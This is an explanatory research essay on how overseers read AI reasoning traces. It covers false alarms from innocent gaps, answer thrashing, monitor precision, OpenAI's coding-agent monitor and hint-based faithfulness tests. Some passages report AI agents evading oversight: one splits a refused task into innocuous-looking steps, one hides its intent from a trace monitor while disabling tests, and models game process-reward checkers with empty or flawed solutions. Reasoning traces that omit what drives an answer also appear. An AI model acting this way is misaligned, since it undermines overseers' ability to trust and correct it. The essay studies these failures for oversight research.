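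The same models could do much better on other problems. On traces from MATH that contained the reasoning models' own errors, Phi-3-Mini scored 79 per cent and OLMo-3-7B scored 70, though Llama-3.2-1B scored only 50. The low scores on GPQA may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the science than to strange wording. Li and colleagues likewise argue that a monitor can fail on a faithful trace because the reasoning is too difficult for it. To isolate the effect of language, an experimenter could give an overseer honest traces in their original wording and in plain translation, and compare how many it flags in each version.

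Anthropic measured illegibility and unfaithfulness separately in Mythos 5, using another Claude model as the judge. Reasoning counted as unfaithful if it would be an important surprise to someone who had read only the model's replies. The judge found clearly more illegible reasoning in Mythos 5 than in three earlier Claude models, but no more unfaithful reasoning than in two of them and much less than in the third. Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding a secret task from a monitor that read its reasoning, although tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested the opposite. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is harder to monitor than Anthropic's recent Opus models but no harder than Mythos Preview.

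This suggests that a model's writing can become stranger without becoming less honest. But the judge could only compare a reply with reasoning it understood, so its verdict is least reliable for the passages hardest to read.

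## Slips between the decision and the action

A model can reason clearly, reach a decision, and then seem to do something else. The coding agent, for example, might decide to fix the function but send the edit to the test file by mistake. The few existing measurements suggest that such slips are rare, so an overseer probably can't excuse many mismatches as accidents of this kind. More often, the overseer has misread the decision, or the decision never followed from the reasoning.

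### Stated and executed moves in poker

Poker suits this kind of test because a player has only a few possible moves, and a program can work out a reasonable one for each situation. For *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) built a Texas Hold'em simulator in which language models took all the seats. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands against copies of themselves. The four copies at a table had different instructions. One had to reason step by step, write its decision on a line beginning with "DECISION", and then give its move in a format the simulator could execute.

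Wang used two programs to compare decisions with moves. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found as the decision. The other read the decision from the tagged line. The table gives the percentage of decisions that didn't match the move and, in brackets, the percentage of responses each program could read.

| Model | Decision guessed from phrases | Decision read from the tag |
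|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 (51) | 0.7 (95) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 (76) | 1.8 (100) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure (0.7) | 1.4 (62) |

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the phrase program had almost nothing to read.

Suppose a model writes "I should raise here, though against a tighter player it would be best to call", and then raises. The program finds two phrases, takes the last one and records a decision to call. It then counts the raise as a mismatch, although the model did what it had decided. A model that reasons carefully usually mentions the moves it rejects, so this error has many opportunities to occur.

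The comparison is less reliable for Haiku than for Flash-Lite. Haiku's margins of error suggest that its first figure comes from about 200 decisions and its second from about 1,900. Most of the 1,900 probably come from a separate run with a stricter format, so the format could explain some of the difference. Flash-Lite's margins are consistent with a single set of about 440 decisions, and its mismatches fell almost as sharply.

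The tag also makes consistency easy, because the model writes its decision just before its move and only has to repeat one word. A coding agent may announce a plan and act on it many steps later, so it could slip more often. Comparing the tag with the move won't catch every mismatch. If the reasoning favours a call but the tag and the move are both "raise", the mismatch is between the reasoning and the decision.

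Wang didn't test an overseer model, which should interpret a sentence about two moves better than a program that matches phrases. But unless the model being overseen states its decision plainly, the overseer, like the program, has to infer the decision from text that weighs several options.

If the coding agent meant to fix the function but sent the edit to the wrong file, the test file should now contain code written for the function. If the edit instead changes the result that the test expects, the agent wrote it for the test, so a misdirected edit is not a good explanation.

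### Breaking a rule the model has just restated

Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. In another run of 150 hands, four copies of Haiku had to write out four things before each move: their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

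If the pot holds 50 chips and a player must pay 10 to stay in, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The player breaks even by winning one time in six. The rule was:

- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly and should have raised under it, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. It called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

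Wang checked the play by calculating the true equity from 500 simulated deals and applying nearly the same rule to it. Haiku's decisions matched the result 62.1 per cent of the time. Wang could analyse 653 of the decisions that didn't match. In 38 per cent of them, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15. Another 29 per cent were close calls. In the remaining 33 per cent, or 218 decisions, Haiku broke the rule it had just written down.

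All but one of those 218 decisions (99.5 per cent) were too cautious. Haiku called, checked or folded when it should have raised. Most weren't close, since its own estimate of its equity was on average 0.19 above the level at which it should have raised. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions.

Wang then told some copies of Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of the hand. They broke the rule in 6.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 13.9 per cent for copies at the same table without this instruction. They also agreed with the reference more often (68.8 per cent compared with 60.6). Almost all their mistakes were still cautious.

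Giving a model the rule alone had not helped in the main games. Copies of Haiku that received the rule but wrote no reasoning agreed with the reference 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for copies that reasoned step by step without the rule. Haiku seems to have been able to identify the right action but biased against taking it.

DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 3.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent for Haiku in the equivalent run. More of its mistakes came from poor estimates of equity, and about four-fifths of its large errors were underestimates. Like Haiku, it erred on the side of caution, but it did so at an earlier step, by underestimating equity.

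### One-sided errors

Of the 218 errors, 217 were cautious. Accidental errors should go in all directions, so these clearly have a common cause, and an overseer might reasonably suspect a motive. But Haiku does not seem to have been hiding the cause, since in the example it wrote its reason next to its decision. A habit can produce errors as consistently as a plan can, and Wang attributes these to a habit of hedging, in which phrases such as "a weak hand" override the calculation.

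Two features of the test probably made the errors more one-sided. First, raising is the boldest move available, so a player who should raise and doesn't can only err towards caution. The 99.5 per cent figure would mean less if the rule required a raise in most hands. Second, the rule is crude. When a player can stay in without betting more, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5 per cent chance of winning. A good player would often just check in that position, so some of Haiku's departures from the rule may have been sensible.

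A one-sided pattern of errors can still reveal something that a trace leaves out. GPT-5.2's answers to the car dilemma suggested a preference about whom to save that its explanation had omitted, while Haiku's errors suggested a caution that Haiku had mentioned. In both cases, the direction of the errors helps an overseer work out their cause, but the overseer has to read the text to learn whether the model disclosed it.

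It also matters who benefits from the errors. Nobody reading Haiku's trace would have objected to timid play, and it didn't help Haiku hide anything. If a coding agent always departed from its plans in ways that made a test easier to pass, a reader would have good reason to object, and the agent might have a reason to leave the departures out of its trace. Even then, training could have produced the pattern by rewarding passed tests, without the agent considering its reader.

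Haiku's errors fell by half when Wang instructed it to stop hedging, which is consistent with a habit. But a model with a hidden preference might also obey a direct order, so an overseer shouldn't treat a similar improvement as proof that the earlier errors were innocent.

### Answer thrashing

Sometimes a model decides on one answer and writes another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a case from training. The model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres, then wrote that the answer was 48. It noticed the mistake, worked out 24 again, and wrote 48 again. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote, and later it suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its last line of working gave 24, but its final answer was 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

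The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training gave 48, so the model had received more reward for the wrong answer. Anthropic thinks the model had memorized 48 and that this memory conflicted with its reasoning. Evidence from inside the network supports this. The researchers traced the answer to a feature that makes the model more likely to write 48, and found that it was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. It described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

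An overseer could easily mistake this for cheating. The final answer contradicts the trace but matches the answer key, as it would if the model had found the key and copied from it. The model's repeated complaints make an accident much more plausible here. If the model had given the memorized number without complaining, the trace would have been a tidy derivation of 24 followed by an answer of 48, and the overseer would have needed to check the key for errors and the agent's log for any sign that it had opened the key.

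Answer thrashing is very rare. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic estimates that it occurs in about one in 10,000 training transcripts. That is about 70 per cent less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, where the rate was therefore roughly three in 10,000. Anthropic had not seen such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it doesn't expect thrashing to occur often in real use of either model.

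Anthropic also revised its explanation. Mythos Preview thrashed over variable names in code as well as over answers, which a wrong answer key can't explain. Anthropic now suggests that any memorized sequence can cause thrashing. A coding agent might then write a familiar name instead of the one it meant, which would look to an overseer like a departure from its plan. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty list, which an overseer might mistake for a refusal or for deliberately poor work.

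The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes another cause, which is interference from safeguards. Anthropic had been developing safeguards that altered the model's capabilities as it ran, to make it less useful for building frontier language models. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing, this time in deployed copies of the model. The launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, and Anthropic has since replaced it with a safeguard that passes requests for help building frontier language models to a less capable model. An overseer may therefore need to know what other controls are acting on a model before interpreting an odd answer.

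Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on answer thrashing, but it reports that the model expressed distress slightly less often in training than other recent models. Distress is only a rough guide to thrashing, because a model may express it for other reasons, such as failing repeatedly at a hard task.

The model in the triangle example openly announced its mistake over and over. But any model can write that it did something by accident. Thrashing occurs at a rate of about one in 10,000, so it can't explain many mismatches, and an overseer should look for the struggle in the trace before accepting thrashing as the explanation.

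### Acting against a correct belief

A model may also act against information it has, with no visible sign of conflict. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it a nine-by-nine maze, printed as text, in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole maze, wrote a reasoning trace and moved one square up, down, left or right. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

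The researchers needed to know what the model believed and what it wanted. For its beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, and whether it had the key and the door was open. For its wants, they worked backwards from its moves to estimate how much it valued each situation. They then calculated

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

where both values depend on the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose that, given those beliefs, moving up is worth 2.0 and moving left is worth 1.6. A model that moves left has a gap of 0.4, and a model that moves up has a gap of zero.

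When the model had to move without reasoning, the average gap between its moves and its beliefs was 0.467. Reasoning first reduced the gap to 0.268. The beliefs were also harder to read after reasoning. In maze states the probe had not seen in training, it identified the model's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The smaller gap therefore doesn't seem to have come from a clearer picture of the maze.

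The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it may come from errors in the researchers' estimates of the model's values. Those estimates predicted only 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, while guessing at random among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Okcu and colleagues also took three decisions in which the model had walked into a wall and asked it separately about the same maze. Each time, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases can only illustrate the problem, and the model may not have worked out that the way was blocked until it was asked.

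A larger test gave a similar result. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about its situation. Its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, all six answers remained correct, so a mistaken belief about those facts could not explain the change.

As in the poker games, however, the model nearly always did what it had decided to do, and the problems arose earlier. When the researchers interrupted the model at the end of its reasoning, it chose the move it went on to make in all 1,276 decisions they tested. Its preference had typically settled about halfway through the trace.

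The wording of a trace can also lead a model to a decision that conflicts with what it has learned. The researchers added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 per cent, the added sentence changed its choice every time. When that probability was 95 per cent or more, the sentence still changed its choice in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in about one case in ten. A careless remark in the model's own reasoning might have a similar effect.

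Larger models show a related gap when they use tools. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required, and separately let them do the task as they liked. When a task required no tools, GPT-5 recognised this 94 per cent of the time but avoided using any only 59 per cent of the time. GPT-4o showed the opposite gap, recognising that it needed no tools 24 per cent of the time but using none 46 per cent of the time. A model's answers about a task can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, in either direction.

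This weakens one of the most natural arguments that a model is concealing something, which is that it knew better and acted anyway. A model gains nothing by walking into a wall, so it more likely failed to use what it knew. But a coding agent that changes a test it correctly says is sound gains a passing result. The belief-action gap could describe that case too, because it measures only whether an action fits the model's beliefs and values, and Okcu and colleagues caution that it doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure. An overseer that accepted the gap as an excuse would have to excuse every agent that knowingly broke a rule.

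## How innocent gaps multiply false alarms

Each kind of innocent gap is uncommon, and most honest traces have none. But an overseer that reads every trace in a training run may see a thousand honest traces for each one that conceals something, so innocent gaps can produce far more flags than concealment does.

The number of false alarms from a gap depends on how common the gap is and how often the overseer flags it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the sum of these products over all the causes:

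FPR = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + … + sₙ × fₙ

Each s is the share of honest traces with a given kind of gap, and the f beside it is the chance that the overseer flags such a trace. Honest traces with no gap have their own term. A trace with two gaps counts only under the main one, so the shares add up to 1.

Precision also depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of all traces that conceal something, and on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of those that the overseer catches:

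precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

### An invented example

Suppose an overseer reads 100,000 traces, of which 100 conceal something and 99,900 are honest. The overseer catches 90 of the 100. All the figures here are invented.

| Honest traces | Share of honest traces (%) | Chance of a flag (%) | Added to FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Unwritten step | 3 | 20 | 0.60 |
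| Silent repair | 1 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Odd style | 2 | 15 | 0.30 |
| No gap | 90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.89 |

Even a false positive rate of 1.89 per cent produces about 1,888 false alarms. The overseer also flags 90 real cases, so only 90 of its 1,978 flags are correct, a precision of 4.6 per cent. If no honest trace had a gap, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and precision would be 47 per cent.

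One honest trace in ten has a gap, and those traces cause 95 per cent of the false alarms. Silent repairs are the rarest gap in the table, but the overseer flags half of them, so they cause more than a quarter of the false alarms. Slips between decision and action would add only ten false alarms if they occurred in one trace in 10,000, roughly Anthropic's estimate for answer thrashing, and the overseer flagged every one.

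Improving one part of the overseer doesn't help much. If the overseer caught all 100 concealing traces, precision would rise only to 5.0 per cent. If it flagged 5 per cent of silent repairs instead of 50, precision would be 5.9 per cent. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09 per cent, some 21 times lower than it is.

Telling the overseer to ignore one kind of gap can make things worse. Suppose that 40 of the 90 concealing traces it catches look like traces with an unwritten step. If it stops flagging unwritten steps, it avoids about 600 false alarms but also misses those 40 traces. It then catches only half of the concealing traces, and its precision falls to 3.7 per cent.

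Precision can also change while the overseer stays the same. If training for brevity raised the share of terse traces from 4 to 20 per cent, precision would fall to 2.5 per cent, even though the model concealed no more than before. In a test where half of the traces conceal something, the same overseer would have a precision of 98 per cent. A developer who relied on such a test would greatly overestimate the overseer's precision in a real training run.

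Even at a precision of 4.6 per cent, flags are a good way to choose traces for closer review, because a flagged trace is about 45 times as likely to conceal something as a trace picked at random. But reviewers who see 21 false alarms for every real case may get used to dismissing flags.

### Long tasks

The figures so far assume one verdict per trace. An overseer that checks each step separately has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags an honest step with probability p, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

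1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an overseer wrongly flags each honest step with an independent probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest 200-step task is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of such tasks, the overseer could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 20,000.

In practice the flags won't be independent. A model that writes tersely at one step probably does so at the next, so false alarms will cluster in some traces. Fewer than 18 per cent of honest traces would then have a flag, but those traces would often have several, which a reviewer might take as stronger evidence of concealment than it is.

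### Measured rates

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four monitors that check a trace step by step for faulty reasoning rather than concealment. They also ran the monitors on 193 error-free mathematical solutions, where every flag was a false alarm.

| Monitor | Solutions wrongly flagged | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash with a list of error types | 2 | 1.04 |
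| Gemini-3-Flash without the list | 2 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4o with a fact-checking prompt | 163 | 84.46 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Wang and colleagues counted a low score as a flag.

The worst and best monitors differed in both model and prompt. Under the fact-checking prompt, GPT-4o had to be strict and point out any factual error in an "answer", which was really the solution up to the current step. GPT-4o may therefore have treated unfinished solutions as wrong. Under both Gemini prompts, the monitor had to judge only the current step and not count guesses, hypotheses or questions as errors. Models often write such things while they work, so these instructions could prevent many false alarms.

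The comparison doesn't show how much was due to the prompt, because Wang and colleagues didn't report GPT-4o's false positive rate with the more tolerant instructions. Another of their tests suggests that the prompt mattered a lot. On 450 faulty solutions, GPT-4o found the first wrong step 36 per cent of the time with the fact-checking prompt and 66 to 69 per cent with the other two. A monitor fails this test if it flags a sound step before the first wrong one, so false alarms probably account for at least some of the difference.

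In the invented example, a false positive rate of 1.04 per cent would give a precision of about 8 per cent if the overseer still caught 90 cases. But that rate comes from only two flags in 193 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.7 per cent. It could also be higher on ordinary honest traces, which can contain silent repairs, unlike solutions without errors. The list of error types includes steps that contradict each other and conclusions with no reasoning before them, so a monitor that applied it strictly would flag many silent repairs and unwritten steps.

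False alarms also become more common on harder problems. *FreePRM* (2025) gives results for several older process reward models on four sets of problems, from school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The table shows the percentage of correct solutions that each model wrongly flagged and, in brackets, the percentage of faulty solutions in which it found the first error.

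| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1 (61.8) | 37.8 (43.8) | 68.1 (17.9) | 58.1 (14.0) |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 1.0 (33.8) | 27.8 (21.7) | 56.9 (8.2) | 54.8 (9.6) |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8.3 (32.4) | 18.0 (18.0) | 28.9 (15.0) | 27.0 (14.2) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd-PRM | 4.1 (46.4) | 3.4 (18.9) | 6.2 (7.4) | 5.0 (4.0) |

RLHFlow's model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of correct solutions to school problems and more than half of those to olympiad problems. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, so there are more steps to flag, and the models may also have failed to follow the reasoning. The last model in the table raised few false alarms on any of the problem sets, but on Omni-MATH it found the error in only 4 per cent of faulty solutions.

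A developer can adjust this balance by changing the score that a step needs to pass, but only within limits. As *FreePRM* raised that score, false alarms increased steadily. The number of errors found rose at first and then fell sharply, probably because the checker was flagging sound steps before it reached the faulty ones.

### OpenAI's coding agents

Few developers have published figures from monitors in daily use, but OpenAI has done so for the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each session, including the reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns it a category and a severity level. People then review the suspicious cases.

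The monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one session in 20,000. The overseer in the invented example flagged traces about 400 times as often. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, the false positive rate for moderate alerts would be no more than about 0.005 per cent. Tarre gives no figure for false alarms, so the monitor's precision is unclear. The deliberate tests would also make precision look better than it is in ordinary use, because they add real cases to the sessions.

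The rate is probably low largely because the monitor flags behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with OpenAI's rules, and an honest trace with a missing step usually conflicts with neither. The monitor also judges whole sessions, so its errors don't multiply with every step. Judging whole sessions also makes it easier to catch misbehaviour spread across several steps. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways round the restriction, and split the work into small steps so that none of them looked wrong by itself. A step-by-step overseer would have to be very suspicious to catch this, and would therefore raise many more false alarms.

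OpenAI said that it could not yet measure with confidence the rate at which its monitor misses cases on real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

### When a flag costs the model reward

Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the invented overseer flags a trace. On average, an honest trace with no gap then loses 0.001, a terse one loses 0.1, and one with a silent repair loses 0.5. A concealing trace loses 0.9, but concealment is so rare that honest traces receive 95 per cent of all penalties.

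If all of a model's responses to a problem are honest, the penalty favours whichever one looks best to the overseer. The model might start writing down reasons it used to leave out, which is what the developer wants. But it could also add padding, or give a tidy but false account of its reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it had done a mental sum.

In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, penalties taught the agent to hide its intent from an overseer that saw only its reasoning trace. OpenAI notes that the agent could quietly disable a test only because the overseer couldn't see its edits. An overseer that compared the trace with the edits would have been harder to fool, although the agent might then have learned to write a plausible reason for them. The penalised agent also solved more tasks honestly, and OpenAI thought light pressure could improve a model. It still urged extreme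 caution, because a developer would find it hard to tell when the model had started hiding its intent.

More recent work shows how quickly a model can learn what a checker likes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition mathematics problems, using only the scores from a process reward model as the reward. They tried two such checkers:

- With Skywork's checker, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the model never got more than about 4 per cent of the answers right. It had learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions.
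- With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the checker found nothing to mark down.

The Qwen checker wrongly flagged only 3.63 per cent of correct solutions in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, but a low false positive rate on ordinary traces doesn't show that a checker is safe to train against.

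Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain from Skywork's checker came from style. They had the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had scored 0.246 before training, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, depended on the wording.

These are extreme conditions. A developer would normally also reward right answers, which would rule out the empty sentence. The problems were too hard for such a small model to learn much from, and the checkers looked for errors, not concealment.

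The evidence on padding is mixed. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that rewards for individual steps are noisy and that models can exploit them by writing "verbose but vacuous intermediate steps". But when Tiwari and colleagues lengthened or shortened the wording of existing solutions while keeping the steps, the average scores from a Qwen and a Skywork checker changed by no more than 0.04.

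Models trained to explain themselves faithfully have even given shorter explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserted stray words or users' opinions into prompts and rewarded explanations that correctly reported whether these had an influence. The explanations shortened most when the model reported no influence, and the model didn't just copy parts of the prompt to be safe. This reward had an advantage over an overseer's flags because the experimenters had planted the influences themselves and didn't have to guess from the text whether something was missing.

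Rationalization is harder to rule out than padding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, argues that a reward model that scores the trace along with the answer encourages fluent, confident rationalizations. All the faithfulness measures the survey reviews rely on behaviour, so a model that learned to rationalize could score well on them.

### Evidence that training on flags can help

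The strongest evidence in favour comes from self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a model that looks at a road, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plots a path. A second model, the critic, checks five pairs for consistency, such as the justification and the path. The reward was roughly

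reward = −(distance from the human driver's path) + ln c₁ + ln c₂ + … + ln c₅

Each c is the critic's probability that one pair is consistent. If the critic assigns 90 per cent to each of the five pairs, the model loses about 0.5. If it assigns 20 per cent to one of them instead, the model loses about 2.0. An honest trace with an unclear link therefore incurs a substantial penalty, even if the plotted path is perfect.

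Foutter and colleagues tested the models on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Before reinforcement learning, all five pairs were consistent in 27.7 per cent of traces. Training on driving error alone raised this to 43.4 per cent. Adding the critic raised it to 61.4 per cent, though the driving was slightly less accurate. Another version, which rewarded the model for reasoning like an expert, reached 57.5 per cent. Much of the improvement was therefore possible without penalizing mismatches.

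These gains may overstate the change in the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training examples and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write a perfectly consistent trace while computing its action some other way.

They also edited hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes and checked whether both the reasoning and the path responded, so a plausible explanation alone would not pass. The model trained with the critic succeeded in five scenes (7.6 per cent) and the one trained on driving error alone succeeded in three (4.5 per cent). That difference is too small to show that the reasoning had become more faithful.

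False alarms can also depend on which model judges the reasoning. *CORA* (2026) trained a small model to judge whether reasoning supports an answer, and used its judgments as a reward when training models that work with images. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge instead, the model trained with that reward gave less accurate answers. *CORA* suggests that GPT-4o-mini may have relied on its own knowledge when it judged the reasoning. An overseer that does this could penalise an honest trace only because the overseer would have solved the problem differently.

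Traces can still change when flags are left out of training. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, models more often gave answers that contradicted their own reasoning. In the driving experiment, training on driving error alone reduced such mismatches. A developer who doesn't penalize the model for flags may therefore have more or fewer mismatches to explain.

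### Weak pressure and rare omissions

A small amount of pressure on a model's traces may do no measurable harm. When OpenAI accidentally graded traces, the grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's review, OpenAI then tested how much pressure it takes to change a model's traces. All but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than the accident had, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

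The reviewer found this reassuring about those properties but pointed out that other properties might change faster. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one trace in 1,000, and the grader marks down only those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and a general score for monitorability would not fall. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that something like this had happened.

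OpenAI has also found that several frontier models are poor at changing their reasoning on request, which suggests they would struggle to disguise it. This finding is less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor.

Training a model on an overseer's flags will usually reduce the number of flags, but the drop alone doesn't show why. In the invented example, the 1,978 flags might fall to 200 because the model now writes its reasons down, or because it has learned which stories the overseer accepts. In the second case, many of the 100 traces that involve concealment would also go unflagged. A developer could find out which had happened by planting known cases of concealment and counting how many the overseer still caught.

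## Rerunning the model to see whether the missing content appears

When an overseer flags a trace for missing content, the developer can run the model again. If the agent that edited the test file explains the same edit in other runs, the omission in the flagged run may have been accidental. The developer can also ask the agent to supply the missing content, have it do the missing step without writing anything, or change how a reader would react to the content. None of these methods requires access to the network's internal activity. Most of the published evidence comes from plain reruns with hints.

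### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava ran the standard hint test on multiple-choice questions. A model first answered each question without help. It then answered again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, chosen at random. If it switched to the suggested answer, a second model read the trace and judged whether it clearly said that the hint had influenced the answer. If it didn't, the test counted the trace as unfaithful. There were three kinds of hint:

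- Professor: a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C.
- Metadata: a block of machine-readable labels that includes the answer.
- Black squares: squares that mark the right answer in a few worked examples and the suggested answer in the question itself.

The test classified about 80 per cent or more of the traces from three small models as unfaithful, whatever the hint. In July 2026 Zaman and Srivastava published a fuller version of the paper with two larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. For 500 science questions from the OpenbookQA set, the table gives the percentage of traces classified as unfaithful and, in brackets, the number of answers that switched.

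| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 (54) | 100 (36) | 100 (39) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 (292) | 99 (488) | 100 (27) |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 (179) | 100 (368) | 100 (45) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65 (84) | 94 (156) | 100 (65) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69 (174) | 97 (488) | 100 (6) |

More training in reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to mention hints more often. It did at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one evaluation and 20 per cent on another.

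Results like these have made some researchers pessimistic about traces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test treats incomplete traces as unfaithful. They also point out that a trace can pass by crediting a hint that made no difference. Many of the same traces counted as faithful under two other measures, which are based on whether the answer depends on the trace or on the steps in it.

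The hint may also have had nothing to do with the switch. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 science questions twice without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the right answers, a hint test would have attributed all 16 switches to the hint and counted the reasoning as unfaithful wherever it didn't mention the hint.

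Zaman and Srivastava avoided this kind of variation by having the models always write the most likely next token. But any change to a prompt can change a close decision. The black squares changed Llama-3.3-70B's answers to only six of 500 questions, and in some of those cases the model may have had no influence to report.

### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

If a trace leaves out the hint only because it compresses the reasoning, another attempt at the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava measured this with faithful@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

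faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model switched to the suggested answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 16 samples switched and two of them mention the hint. For k = 4, there are 1,820 ways to choose four samples and 1,001 ways to choose four that don't mention it, so

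faithful@4 = 1 − 1,001 / 1,820 = 0.45

For k = 1 the score is 2/16, or 0.125. For k = 8 it is 0.77.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled each question 128 times and calculated the score for values of k up to 32. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 by k = 32. Scores rose only slowly with metadata and hardly at all with black squares, although Qwen-3-32B improved steadily with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a label or a square, as worth acknowledging.

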